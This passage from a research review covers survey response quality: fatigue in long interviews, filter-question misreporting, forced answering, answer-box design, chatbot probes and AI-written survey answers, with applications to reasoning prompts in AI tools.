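However, shortening a questionnaire doesn't necessarily improve the answers much. *Surely Shorter is Better?* reports a 2021 experiment in Austria that compared two self-completion versions of the European Social Survey, one taking about 50 minutes and the other about 35. The only clear difference was a small one in response rates. The 15 minutes may have mattered so little because both versions were long and people filling in a questionnaire alone can stop for a rest.

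### Long household interviews

In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) studied much longer interviews, averaging about two and a half hours. They interviewed about 5,600 people, mostly women, in rural Liberia and Malawi before and after a trial of cash grants. Every interview began with the same questions about the household and its farming, which took well over an hour. Three modules of about 22 minutes each followed, in one of six orders assigned at random. The section on assets, for example, started after 80 minutes on average in one order and after 106 minutes in another.

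The researchers estimated the effect of an extra hour using only the differences in timing that the random order had created. Simply comparing people by how many minutes had passed before a section began would have mixed the effect of time with differences between households. A household that grows many crops has to answer more farming questions, so it reaches the later sections later, and it may also own more and spend more.

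| What people reported | Average | Change per extra hour | Change as a share of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gifts, loans and other transfers given | 0.33 per person | -0.21 | -64% |
| Purchases on credit | 0.37 per person | -0.10 (weaker evidence) | -26% |
| Shocks to the household | 13.0% of listed items | -2.5 points | -19% |
| Food bought | 20.3% of listed items | -2.5 points | -12% |
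| Durable goods owned | 17.6% of listed items | -0.1 points (not significant) | -1% |

Interviewers asked people for a count in the first two rows and went through a list of items in the others. The declines may have been smaller with lists because a list can jog a tired person's memory, but the topics also differed, so we can't tell whether the format was the reason.

Reported spending on food fell by 25% per extra hour, twice the decline in the number of foods. People may also have reported spending less on the foods they did mention.

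These hourly figures are extrapolations, because randomizing the order moved sections by only about half an hour. Over that half hour, reported food spending fell by about an eighth. The experiment also can't show when the decline begins, since everyone had answered questions for more than an hour before the order changed. The interviewers were getting tired too, and a tired interviewer might read the list faster or accept a quick "no".

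*Are we done yet?* (Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia, 2021) found a similar decline by changing the order of people instead of topics. In rural Ghana, one respondent per household described every member's work, and the researchers randomised the order of the members. Each step down the list reduced the number of activities reported for a person by 2.2%. The average loss was 7.9%, but it was closer to 11% for women and young people. Fatigue can therefore distort comparisons between groups if some of them usually come later. If an AI tool always listed its suggestions about wording before those about method, users might scrutinise the suggestions about method less.

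Other experiments differ on how much position matters. Jeong and colleagues cite a telephone survey in Ethiopia in which asking about diet 15 minutes later in the interview reduced the variety of foods people reported by 8% to 17%. They also cite a study of Kenyan farmers in which the order of skill tests and technical questions made no difference.

### Thirty choices in a row

People keep answering surprisingly well in some repetitive tasks. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between made-up options whose features the researchers vary at random. In one such experiment in 2015, political scientists showed 30 pairs of imaginary presidential candidates, far more than most such studies use, to each of 4,921 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each pair appeared in a table with between 4 and 20 features, which always included education and party.

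The researchers measured how much these two features changed a candidate's chance of being chosen. If people stopped reading and clicked at random, the effects would shrink towards zero.

| Choice | Effect of education | Effect of party | Variation in choices explained by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 18.6 points | 26.3 points | 10.4% |
| 2nd | 15.2 points | 23.8 points | 7.9% |
| 30th | 14.0 points | 23.3 points | 7.5% |

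Most of the decline came between the first choice and the second. People had more likely worked out a quick way to read the table than grown tired, since tiredness would hardly set in after one choice and then almost stop growing.

The decline after that was very small. Suppose some people started clicking at random between the second choice and the thirtieth, while everyone else answered as before. About 8% of people would have had to do this to produce the drop in the effect of education, and only about 2% to produce the drop in the effect of party. Very few people quit the survey, so tired people dropping out doesn't explain the result. The researchers found the same stability among 1,613 members of another online panel.

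In a companion study, *Beyond the breaking point?*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues tested larger tables. They asked people to choose between Senate candidates or between hotel rooms, and found that adding many features increased satisficing only modestly.

The quality of choices may decline less than that of written answers over a long questionnaire because every choice takes one click, so a careless person saves only the time it takes to read the table. People can always shorten a written answer, and in a grid they can repeat their previous answer. The pairs of candidates also change each time, which may keep people interested.

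A less flattering explanation is that people can make sensible choices with very little thought. Someone who weighs six features in the first choice might look only at party by the twentieth. Their answers would still make sense, and the measured effect of party might even grow. But the researchers found that other features, such as age, military service and policy positions, kept their influence, so most people probably didn't narrow their attention this much.

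The participants were also used to surveys, were paid, and were judging a familiar kind of choice. The researchers warn that people might tire sooner when evaluating something like a complex policy proposal.

In an AI tool, clicking accept or reject resembles one of these choices, while typing a reason resembles a written survey answer. Over a long session, the reasons could become less detailed while the decisions stay about as good. This is more likely when the screen shows everything the user needs in an easily readable form. If judging a suggestion requires opening a source, tired users may skip that step and make worse decisions.

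### Learning to say "no"

People may also give worse answers late in a survey because they have learned how it works. Many surveys use filter questions, which determine whether follow-up questions apply. If only "yes" leads to more questions, people can shorten the survey by falsely answering "no". Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting.

Experiments test the effect of question position by asking the same questions in two orders. The interleaved format puts the follow-ups right after each filter question, while the grouped format puts all the filter questions first.

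| Order | Interleaved | Grouped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Did you buy a monthly bus pass last year? | Did you buy a monthly bus pass last year? |
| 2 | If yes: When? What did it cost? How did you pay? | Did you buy a day ticket? |
| 3 | Did you buy a day ticket? | If yes to the pass: When? What did it cost? How did you pay? |
| 4 | If yes: When? What did it cost? How did you pay? | If yes to the ticket: When? What did it cost? How did you pay? |

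In the interleaved format, a passenger who has just answered three questions about the pass can guess that a "yes" to the day ticket will lead to more questions. In the grouped format, the passenger answers both filter questions before seeing any follow-up questions. If passengers are randomly assigned to the two formats, fewer "yes" answers in the interleaved group suggest that some passengers are answering "no" to avoid the follow-up questions.

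Early experiments of this kind asked about mental health, so people might have said "no" out of embarrassment. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, used mainly topics that aren't sensitive and still generally found a gap between the two formats. The gap grew as people answered more filter questions and was larger when the follow-ups were harder. Both results fit the idea that people learn that "yes" leads to follow-up questions and avoid it more when those questions take more effort.

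Bach, Eckman and Daikeler (2020), in *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*, bring together four sets of data from three countries. The filter questions covered matters such as recent purchases, jobs and leisure. The table gives the share of them that people answered with "yes". (The paper's own table has the labels for the two formats the wrong way round, as its text and later analysis make clear.)

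| Survey | People | Grouped | Interleaved | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands, web, April 2012 | 3,767 | 42.9% | 36.6% | 6.3 points |
| Netherlands, web, May 2012 | 3,601 | 43.3% | 35.6% | 7.7 points |
| Germany, telephone, 2011 | 1,200 | 42.4% | 37.9% | 4.5 points |
| United States, in person, 2013 | 304 | 49.5% | 46.2% | 3.3 points (not significant at 5%) |

Each survey had between 13 and 18 filter questions, so in the first three rows people in the interleaved format each gave roughly one fewer "yes". Bach and colleagues suggest that an interviewer's presence may have made people more honest in the American survey.

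The gap alone doesn't show which format is more accurate. Suppose that 40% of people have had a part-time job, and that the grouped format gives a figure five points higher than the interleaved format. If the figures are 40% and 35%, the grouped format is right, and people given the interleaved format are avoiding the follow-ups. If the figures are 45% and 40%, the interleaved format is right, and people given the grouped format are agreeing by default when faced with a run of short yes/no questions.

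To distinguish avoidance from acquiescence, Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) linked answers from the German telephone survey to official records. The records strongly supported avoidance and gave less support to acquiescence, so the grouped answers were more accurate. Kreuter and colleagues had earlier checked some answers against outside data and found no sign that grouping reduced errors. Eckman and colleagues describe their result as the first clear evidence that it does, but they also found that people don't always underreport in the interleaved format.

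The problem could affect the official measure of inflation, which draws on the US Consumer Expenditure Survey. This survey asks hundreds of questions about purchases and uses the interleaved format in many sections. Half of its interviewers said that people frequently learned to avoid saying "yes". The survey is too important to experiment on, so in *Underreporting of Purchases in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey*, Eckman (2021) copied three of its sections into a web survey and randomly assigned 2,198 people to the interleaved or grouped format. Eckman then used the results to predict what 932 people in the official survey would have said in the grouped format, and concluded that they had underreported purchases by about five percentage points. The estimate assumes that the web respondents were similar to the official ones after adjusting for characteristics such as age and income, and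 nobody can check this assumption.

Grouping the questions also has drawbacks. Kreuter and colleagues found that people left more follow-up questions unanswered in the grouped format. In interviews for *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions* (Clark-Fobia, Kephart and Nelson, 2018), people preferred the interleaved format because they could think about one item at a time.

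### Separating avoidance from tiredness

Tiredness and learned avoidance of follow-up questions can produce the same false "no". A tired passenger doesn't bother to remember the day ticket, while a passenger avoiding follow-ups remembers it and denies it. Krosnick's definition of satisficing easily covers the tired passenger but fits the other less well, because someone avoiding follow-ups may have done all the mental work and then given an answer they knew was wrong. Jeong and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite way, for avoiding follow-ups and not for the effects of tiredness.

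The filter experiments don't fully separate fatigue from avoidance of follow-up questions. In the interleaved format, a late filter question comes after more follow-ups, so people are also more tired when they reach it. Harder follow-ups are also more tiring and give people more reason to avoid them.

Jeong and colleagues tested for learned avoidance in telephone surveys of 780 people from their sample. They interviewed each person for 30 to 40 minutes every two months, and began randomising the order of some sections only after many rounds, when people should have known that answering "no" saved time. People still reported fewer foods when the food section came later in the call. Learned avoidance alone wouldn't explain this, because people would have said "no" from the start of each call. Moving the section about eleven minutes later, the largest shift the random order produced, lowered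 the share of listed foods they reported by about 2 percentage points from an average of 22%. The results for transfers and savings were not significant.

This counts against avoidance as the whole explanation, but people may know how to avoid questions and do so only once they are tired. Jeong and colleagues also argue that if forgetting were the only problem, reports of memorable things should decline less than reports of forgettable ones, and they see declines in both. But reports of durable goods, which are hard to forget, barely changed, while reports of household shocks, which should also be memorable, fell by more than reports of food. They conclude that both mechanisms may contribute.

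Members of the Dutch panel got the same questionnaire in April and May, with a new random assignment to format each time. In May, many people in the grouped format had already seen the follow-ups a month earlier, yet the group said "yes" as often as the April group had. Either they had forgotten that a "yes" led to follow-ups, or knowing this wasn't enough to make them lie. The avoidance in the interleaved format may therefore depend on having just answered the follow-ups.

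If avoidance comes from low motivation, people who were reluctant to take part should do it more. Bach and colleagues estimated how likely each person had been to respond, then compared the least likely quarter of respondents with the most likely quarter. The gap between formats was 1.8, 0.9 and 0.2 points larger among reluctant respondents in three of the datasets and 0.4 points smaller in the German one. None of these differences was significant. These results give little support to the large role the theory assigns to motivation, although reluctance to start a survey is only a rough sign of how hard someone will try once they start.

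An experiment could better separate the two mechanisms by making "no" the answer that leads to follow-up questions for half the respondents. Tired people who don't search their memory would still tend to say "no", since nothing has come to mind. People who were avoiding follow-ups would start saying "yes".

The distinction affects how a designer should handle required reasoning prompts. Breaks or fewer suggestions might reduce tiredness, but if the tool requires a reason only for disagreement, a rested user could still agree just to avoid typing one. Requiring a reason for either decision would remove that incentive. A designer could also borrow the grouped format by collecting all eight decisions before asking for any reasons. But that would hide the extra work only the first time, and it would remove the pause at the moment of decision that Tao and colleagues wanted their text box to create.

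## Experiments on compulsory and optional written answers

The survey question most like a required reasoning prompt is a text box that people must fill in before they can continue. Researchers call this setting forced answering, and most survey software offers it as a checkbox. It prevents missing answers but doesn't ensure good ones. Quality is also harder to measure in written answers than in ratings on a scale.

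### Scoring a written answer

The crudest measures are how many people leave the box empty and how much the rest write. In *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2009) also counted themes, or separate points that answered the question, and noted whether people elaborated on any of them. One student gave the people at Washington State University as the reason for choosing it, then described their school spirit. The researchers scored this answer as 45 words and one theme, with elaboration. A second coder checked a tenth of the answers and agreed with the first on themes 79% of the time and on elaboration 83% of the time.

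Other researchers rate the content of the answers. Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, scored each answer from 0 to 2 on relevance, clarity and specificity. For specificity, a generic answer got 0, one that named something specific got 1, and one that added a detailed example got 2. They also measured informativeness by adding up how rare each word is in everyday English, so both length and unusual words raise the score.

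The table applies some of these measures to four invented reasons for accepting or rejecting the suggestion to move the hypothesis to the end.

| Reason | Words | Themes | Relevance | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "asdf" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "it's reasonable" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "This is a good suggestion that will make the whole proposal much better" | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Readers need the hypothesis first" | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

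The longest reason would fit any suggestion from the AI, and the most useful one is five words long. None of the scores shows whether the student thought of the reason before or after clicking.

### When people can't skip

*Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys* (Décieux, Mergener and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment on forced answering with 625 students at two German universities. The questionnaire had about 100 items on relationships and sex. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three versions. In the first, students could skip any question. In the second, trying to skip brought up an error page reminding them to answer everything. The third was also compulsory but included an option such as "I don't want to answer".

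| | Free to skip | Forced | Forced, but could decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to skip a question | 36.1% | 39.0% | 16.9% |
| Quit the survey | 13.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Got an attention check wrong | 12.5% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Admitted answering dishonestly | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |

Requiring answers by itself changed little. The three versions did not differ significantly in drop-out or attention. They differed in reported dishonesty, mainly because fewer people admitted to it when they had been able to decline to answer. Reported dishonesty differed by only 3.6 points between the free and forced versions, which could easily be chance.

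Décieux and colleagues nevertheless conclude that forcing people to answer makes them more likely to quit. Their evidence is that 35% of the 80 students who tried to skip a question in the forced version and saw the error page quit, compared with 9% of the other students in the forced and free versions combined. But these two groups were not randomly assigned, and people who want to skip questions are probably more likely to quit anyway. Overall, about 29 of the 205 students in the forced version quit, as did about 30 of the 219 in the free version.

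Where people quit is more suggestive. Among students who had seen the error page, drop-out rose by 7.5 points at a text box asking what they would change about their partner, and by 8.7 points at a question about sexually transmitted diseases.

Earlier studies found different effects of compulsory answers on drop-out. In *Forced-response in online surveys*, a study at the University of Vienna, 64.1% of people dropped out when they had to answer, compared with 18.6% when they didn't. However, this was a quasi-experiment without full random assignment. Several studies of survey panels found no effect on drop-out. Panel members earn rewards for finishing, which gives them a reason to put up with compulsory questions.

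One reason for the weak results in the German experiment may be that 61% of students in the forced version never tried to skip, so they never discovered that they couldn't. In a later experiment, the researchers told students the rule at the start. *The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior* (Sischka, Décieux et al., 2022) reports that forcing increased irritation and drop-out and shortened written answers. *The influence of Forced Answering on response behavior in Online Surveys* (Sischka et al., 2017), a conference poster on what appears to be the same experiment, gives detailed results for 914 students. Written answers averaged 54 characters in the forced version and 74 in the free one. Meaningless answers rose from 0.8% in the free version to 3.6% in the forced one. Forced students were about 47% more likely to quit at any given point, although the uncertainty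 range is 2% to 111%. Forcing did not increase admitted dishonesty overall.

The average could be shorter in the forced version even if forcing made no one write less, because it includes answers from students who would otherwise have skipped the question. Suppose 80 of 100 students are willing to answer and write 75 characters each, while the other 20 would rather skip. In the free version, those 20 leave the box blank, and the average is 75 if blanks don't count. In the forced version, they type 10 characters each, and the average falls to 62, even though the other 80 write the same answers. Similarly, when a tool starts requiring reasons, the average reason may get worse simply because reluctant users now have to give one.

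### Reactance

Psychologists can also explain bad answers to compulsory questions by reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. The idea goes back to Jack Brehm's work in 1966. A tired person types "fine" because it ends the task, while an annoyed person may quit, invent an answer or write a long complaint. Writing the complaint takes more effort than giving a short honest answer, so low effort can't explain it.

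Fatigue and resentment at having to answer call for different remedies. Making a question easier should help people who are tired but does little for those who are resentful. Letting people decline should reduce resentment, but it also lets tired people skip the question. The two causes can also combine, as Décieux and colleagues describe, because resentment lowers motivation and low motivation leads to satisficing.

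The results fit reactance better than low effort in one respect. Students who had to answer did no worse on the attention checks than students who could decline, but more of them admitted to dishonesty. However, the questions were about sex, and people may lie about that out of embarrassment rather than in protest. Reasons for accepting an AI suggestion are rarely embarrassing, so letting users decline to give one might improve honesty less in an AI tool.

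Sischka et al. measured irritation with statements such as "The questionnaire made me angry". Requiring answers raised irritation by only about 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Angrier participants were much more likely to have quit, but the researchers measured anger after people had quit or finished, so some may have quit for another reason and blamed the questionnaire afterwards. Reactance is therefore a plausible contributor, but the evidence is fairly weak and comes from unpaid participants in one survey. A doctor who has to justify every decision to a computer may resent it more than these participants did.

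A compromise is to let people skip a question and then politely ask them once more. Décieux and colleagues cite work by de Leeuw and colleagues in which this approach produced the highest response rates. In that work, an explicit "prefer not to answer" option increased missing data and often made answers less reliable.

### Bigger boxes and important questions

Researchers have also tried to get fuller answers without making them compulsory. Smyth and colleagues ran three web surveys of students at Washington State University, each with more than 1,000 respondents, and randomly varied the appearance of the open questions and their introductions. They analysed early and late respondents separately because late respondents are probably less motivated.

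Doubling the size of the text box didn't change the length or content of early repliers' answers, but it led late repliers to write three to seven more words. Written messages had larger effects, as these results for late repliers show. The first two rows come from one question and the last two from another.

| Change | Words | Themes | Elaborated on a theme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box twice as large | 26.1 → 32.6 | 2.0 → 2.3 | 48.2% → 61.5% |
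| Note that answers can be longer than the box | 26.1 → 44.9 | 2.0 → 2.4 | 48.2% → 74.5% |
| Statement that the question is very important | 23.0 → 37.4 | 2.2 → 2.8 | 38.0% → 56.7% |
| Request to take their time | 23.0 → 31.2 | 2.2 → 2.3 (not significant) | 38.0% → 61.4% |

The statement about importance increased the number of words by 63% but the number of themes by only 27%, so much of the extra text expanded on points people were already making. That can still be valuable, since a point is more useful when it is explained.

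The effect of the importance statement fits Krosnick's idea that people try harder when they believe their answers matter, but it wasn't consistent. On another question, the statement had no significant effect on words, themes or elaboration when the box was already large. In an earlier survey, a message that combined the statement with the request that respondents take their time added no themes and led 4 to 6 percentage points more people to leave the box empty. Asking for a serious answer may put off people who aren't prepared to give one, and in a tool that doesn't allow blanks, those people would have to type something.

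Other evidence on box size is also mixed. May and Conoscenti (2016) cite a study by Behr and colleagues in which larger boxes produced more words but no new information. In the student experiment in *The Influence of the Answer Box Size on Item Nonresponse*, more students left large boxes empty than small ones. A motivating text increased the number of answers for both sizes.

Dividing the answer box into several smaller ones may work better than enlarging it. *Visual Design and Cognition in List-Style Open-Ended Questions in Web Probing* reports that several small boxes produced more themes and more varied ones than one large box, with no effect on the relevance of answers or on how many people left the question blank. An AI tool could have one box for what a suggestion would improve and another for what it would make worse, which would at least prompt users to look for a reason against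 the suggestion.

### Follow-up questions from a chatbot

An interviewer who gets a thin answer can ask for more, and chatbots can now do the same in web surveys. Jacobsen and colleagues compared four kinds of follow-up question, or probe, in conversations about stress caused by technology. They recruited 64 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and a chatbot based on GPT-4o used one kind of probe with each person. The last column of the table shows each probe adapted for a student who has typed "it's reasonable".

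| Probe | What it asks for | Version for an AI suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptive | Details of what happened | "What did you look at before you decided?" |
| Idiographic | One specific example | "Which sentence in your draft would this improve?" |
| Clarifying | The meaning of a word or phrase | "What do you mean by 'reasonable'?" |
| Explanatory | A cause or reason | "Why did you accept it?" |

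Asking for a specific example worked best overall, and asking why worked worst. Answers to "why" were less relevant than answers to requests for an example or a clarification, and less specific and less clear than answers to requests for an example or a description. The four probes did not differ significantly overall in informativeness, the measure most closely related to length. The differences were therefore mainly in content and could have gone undetected in a word count.

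This is awkward for designers of required reasoning prompts, most of which ask some version of "why?". But repetition may explain part of the result. In the first of three conversations, people using the "why" chatbot sent an average of 11.9 messages, compared with 7.7 for those asked for examples. They also rated its questions 6.3 out of 7 for repetitiveness, compared with 4.6 for the clarifying probe. Asking "why?" once may work better than asking it a dozen times, but a tool that asks for a reason after every suggestion is also repetitive.

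The experiment had only 16 people per probe, and the researchers recruited the four groups through separate studies instead of randomly dividing one pool. No group used an ordinary text box, so the results can't show that probing works better than not probing. Jacobsen and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues in which chatbots got better answers than ordinary surveys.

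### Answers written by AI

People who don't want to write an answer can now have a language model write it. In a survey of about 800 Prolific members, 34% said they had used AI to help with open-ended questions (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*). Fewer than 10% reported using it very often (Zulkey, 2024, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*). The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Many also said they used it when instructions were unclear, which fits the theory that people take more shortcuts on harder tasks. Respondents may have underreported laziness because it is less flattering to admit.

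Newer studies check what people say against what they do. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. It asked some directly about using AI and gave the others a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true, so they don't have to admit to any particular one. It also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers who used it at least weekly, and matched them to records of the studies those workers had completed. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran a survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it.

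| People | Measure | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prolific workers (Sehgal and colleagues) | Said they had ever used AI on a study | 11.3% |
| Prolific workers (Sehgal and colleagues) | Estimate from the list experiment | 14.2% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users (Sehgal and colleagues) | Had ever used ChatGPT on a study | 68.4% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users (Sehgal and colleagues) | Share of studies on which they used it | 1.0% |
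| Prolific, standard survey (Xu and Malkin) | Admitted using AI | 0% |
| Prolific, standard survey (Xu and Malkin) | Flagged for AI use | 8% |
| Mechanical Turk, standard survey (Xu and Malkin) | Admitted using AI | 38.8% |
| Mechanical Turk, standard survey (Xu and Malkin) | Flagged for AI use | 83.7% |

The figures of 68.4% of workers and 1.0% of studies are compatible because the workers had each completed about 1,750 studies on average, and using AI in just one was enough to count as having used it. Use was also very uneven, with 5% of workers responsible for 64% of the assisted studies. The 1.0% figure counts only ChatGPT use and covers studies of every kind, including many that may have had no text boxes, so the share of written answers that involve AI could be much higher.

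AI-written answers differ from human ones in recognisable ways. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared human answers from before ChatGPT's release with AI answers they had generated, and found the AI answers more uniform and more positive. The human answers contained more concrete and emotional language, including more insults. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the typical flagged answer to a question about personal data had 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the others. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) gives an example of the uniformity, in which two participants describing a personal experience with AI both began "At work, I was tasked with" and then described a problem with CSV files, a common data-table format.

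The flagged answers about personal data would look excellent by the measures that Smyth and colleagues used. Those measures show effort only if writing takes effort. Writing 31 words that covered four themes used to require thinking of the themes, but a person can now get the same result by pasting the question into a chatbot without reading it. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, warn that fluent and relevant answers can hide inattention. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 43% of the researchers who had noticed AI-written answers named overly fluent or generic text as a clue.

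A fluent answer doesn't prove a lack of thought either. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes people who use AI for part of a task, such as wording or translation, from those who delegate all of it. A student who weighs a suggestion carefully and has a chatbot tidy up the reason may submit the same text as one who read nothing. Response times don't separate the two well. In Xu and Malkin's survey, flagged participants took a median of about 10 minutes and the others took 6, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

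Xu and Malkin did find one sign of inattention. Only 67% of flagged participants passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 91% of unflagged participants, even though the leading chatbots could all answer it. The researchers suspect that people used AI for the text boxes and clicked through the rest carelessly. But 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the unflagged participants came from Prolific, so the gap may be due more to the platforms than to AI use.

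The same problem is likely to be worse in AI tools, because users already have a system open that can write a plausible reason. A minimum length, like the one for the Australian decision logs, makes users more tempted to have the AI write the reason and doesn't help show who wrote it.

Blocking paste doesn't bring back careful answers. When Xu and Malkin blocked it for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants gave answers such as "yes" to open questions or wrote about something unrelated, such as "traffic jam" in response to a question about data policies. Without AI, some of these people apparently went back to the older kind of perfunctory answer, which is easier to spot.

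## Trials of ways to get more careful answers

Blocking paste makes it harder to fill a text box with a chatbot's answer, but it doesn't motivate people to answer carefully. Krosnick's theory suggests that researchers should make the question easier or give people more reason to try. They can do little about the third cause of satisficing, low ability. They can also try to identify careless respondents and handle their answers separately. Blazek and Siegel (2023) note that reviewers have often covered how to detect satisficing but have paid less attention to preventing it.

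### Simpler questions

Simpler wording should help people with low ability or motivation most, but much of the evidence comes from comparing different questions. Holbrook and colleagues found that harder wording increased order effects among people who hadn't been to college, but the questions with harder wording may also have had harder topics. Experiments that vary the text itself are a fairer test. Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, used one to study whether respondents pay attention. Replacing agree/disagree statements with direct questions is a better-tested simplification, with results ranging from no improvement in answers to a large one.

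A required reasoning prompt such as "Why did you accept this?" is usually easy to understand, and the hard part is judging the suggestion. A designer could make the judgment easier by showing the student the proposal with the hypothesis in its old and new positions. Cutting the suggestion to one line would also save effort, but it might remove the details that reveal a flaw.

### Messages to people who answer too fast

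Frederick Conrad and colleagues tested a simple reminder in six web experiments, reported in *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*. They asked seven questions with numerical answers, such as how many overnight trips the respondent had taken in the past two years. Anyone in the message group who took less than 350 milliseconds per word saw a message that began "You seem to have responded very quickly" and offered a chance to reconsider. By this standard, a student who accepted a 60-word suggestion in under 21 seconds would see the message.

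Among people who sped at least once, the message led to speeding on 10% to 24% fewer questions. In the experiment with the clearest result, the average fell from 2.7 questions to 2.1. Showing the message once worked about as well as showing it after every fast answer.

The message also seemed to work late in the questionnaire. In one experiment, people who got the seven questions after about 60 other questions sped more than people who got them early, but the message seemed to help both groups equally. This is weak evidence, because the message's overall effect in that experiment was small and just missed statistical significance. In another experiment, panel members answered the same questions in July and August and saw the message both times. It worked equally well in both months, but this doesn't show that a single message would have slowed them down for a month.

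Few people were annoyed enough by the message to quit. In every group, no more than 2.4% of the people who answered fast dropped out. In one experiment, seven people quit when the message appeared after every fast answer, compared with none when it never appeared.

But slower answers were not more accurate overall. One experiment used seven arithmetic problems, such as how many of 100 people would get a disease if the chance of getting it is 10%. With the message, 22.6% of people got at least six right, compared with 22.0% without it.

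The same experiment asked a random half of respondents at the start to commit to reading each question carefully and thinking before they answered, and 99% agreed. Those who were asked sped through 2.0 questions on average, compared with 2.4 for those who were not. The table shows how many people got at least six problems right, by education.

| Education | No message | Message | No promise | Promise |
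| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High school or less | 8.9% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Some college | 16.0% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| College degree | 34.3% | 30.9% | 26.8% | 38.8% |

The only significant differences were the message's effect on people with some college and the promise's effect on graduates. Conrad and colleagues had reasoned that the message would help most when the problems were neither too easy nor too hard, and that graduates would find them easy. But only about a third of graduates got six right, so they had room to improve, and the promise seems to have improved their results by 12 points. The message's benefit for people with some college could be due to chance, since accuracy was slightly lower with the message in the other two groups. The evidence for the promise is statistically stronger, but it also comes from one subgroup in one experiment.

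The message reduced straightlining from 12.8% to 9.5% in this experiment but had no significant effect in the three others that measured it. People who had both promised and been assigned to the message group straightlined least, at 6.2%, compared with about 12% in each of the other three groups.

An AI tool could easily show the same message, since it can time every click. The arithmetic results suggest that users would spend longer on each suggestion but not necessarily judge it more accurately.

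### Warnings and promises

Researchers can also try to motivate everyone at the start of a survey. Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, randomly assigned 1,168 members of an American online panel to see one of four messages or none. One message warned that the researchers would check whether people had read the instructions and might discard the answers of those who hadn't. Another added that the answers were anonymous. A third asked people to agree to read carefully, and the fourth offered to show them how their opinions compared with the nation's.

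Clifford and Jerit measured attention with two trap questions, one in the middle of the survey and one at the end. The first seemed to ask which newspaper sections people liked, but the question's introduction told them to tick "Classified" and "None of the above" regardless. Anyone who ticked their real favourites had probably not read the introduction.

| Message | Passed first trap question | Passed second trap question |
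| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38% | 64% |
| Warning of checks | 66% | 79% |
| Warning, with anonymity | 63% | 77% |
| Request for a promise | 46% (weaker evidence) | 76% |
| Offer of feedback | 39% (not significant) | 69% (not significant) |

The warning reduced failures by about 45% on the first trap question and 42% on the second, which suggests that it still worked at the end of the survey. The reduction in percentage points was smaller on the second question (15, compared with 28 on the first) because fewer people in every group failed it, so there were fewer failures to prevent.

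Some of this improvement may have come from people watching for trap questions, because the warning told them to expect simple questions that would test whether they were reading. But the warning also made people spend longer on the survey and skip fewer questions, whereas the promise had neither effect.

Clifford and Jerit also tested whether the messages made people give more flattering answers. Giving a flattering answer takes effort, because a person has to work out the true answer and then edit it. A message that makes people try harder could therefore make them edit more. They counted socially desirable answers to seven questions about topics such as voting, religious attendance and texting while driving.

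No message increased the average number of socially desirable answers. But among people with a college degree, the promise and the offer of feedback each increased it by about 0.4. Among the least educated, most of the messages reduced it, perhaps because people read more carefully and answered more accurately.

Voting records supported this interpretation. The offer of feedback made college graduates who hadn't voted about 31 percentage points more likely to claim they had, though the estimate is imprecise because the group was small. The messages could also distort comparisons between groups. The correlation between education and voting in 2010 was 0.22 in the records. In people's own reports, it was 0.13 without a message and ranged from 0.17 to 0.42 with one. *The Impact of Attentiveness Interventions on Survey Data* (2025) notes that researchers have seldom examined how attempts to increase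 attention affect other kinds of error.

A similar problem could affect AI tools. If a hospital tells doctors that someone will read their reasons for accepting AI advice, some may think harder about the advice, while others may put the extra effort into writing reasons that look good to the reader.

Evidence on promises from elsewhere is mixed. Gallup combined data on 6,178 people from six opt-in panels and concluded that commitment statements "do little to prevent careless responding". One reason may be that a promise is easy to make. Almost everyone clicks "yes", and people who plan to click through the survey without thinking can do the same.

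Promises may work better when they concern a specific act, because people know when they are breaking them. Someone who promises to be careful can skim and still feel careful. Clifford and Jerit (2016) studied people who looked up the answers to political knowledge questions online, which over 40% admitted doing in some student samples. Asking people not to cheat had a modest effect, and asking them to commit to not cheating worked better. A tool could similarly ask users to promise not to have a chatbot write their reasons.

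### Payment

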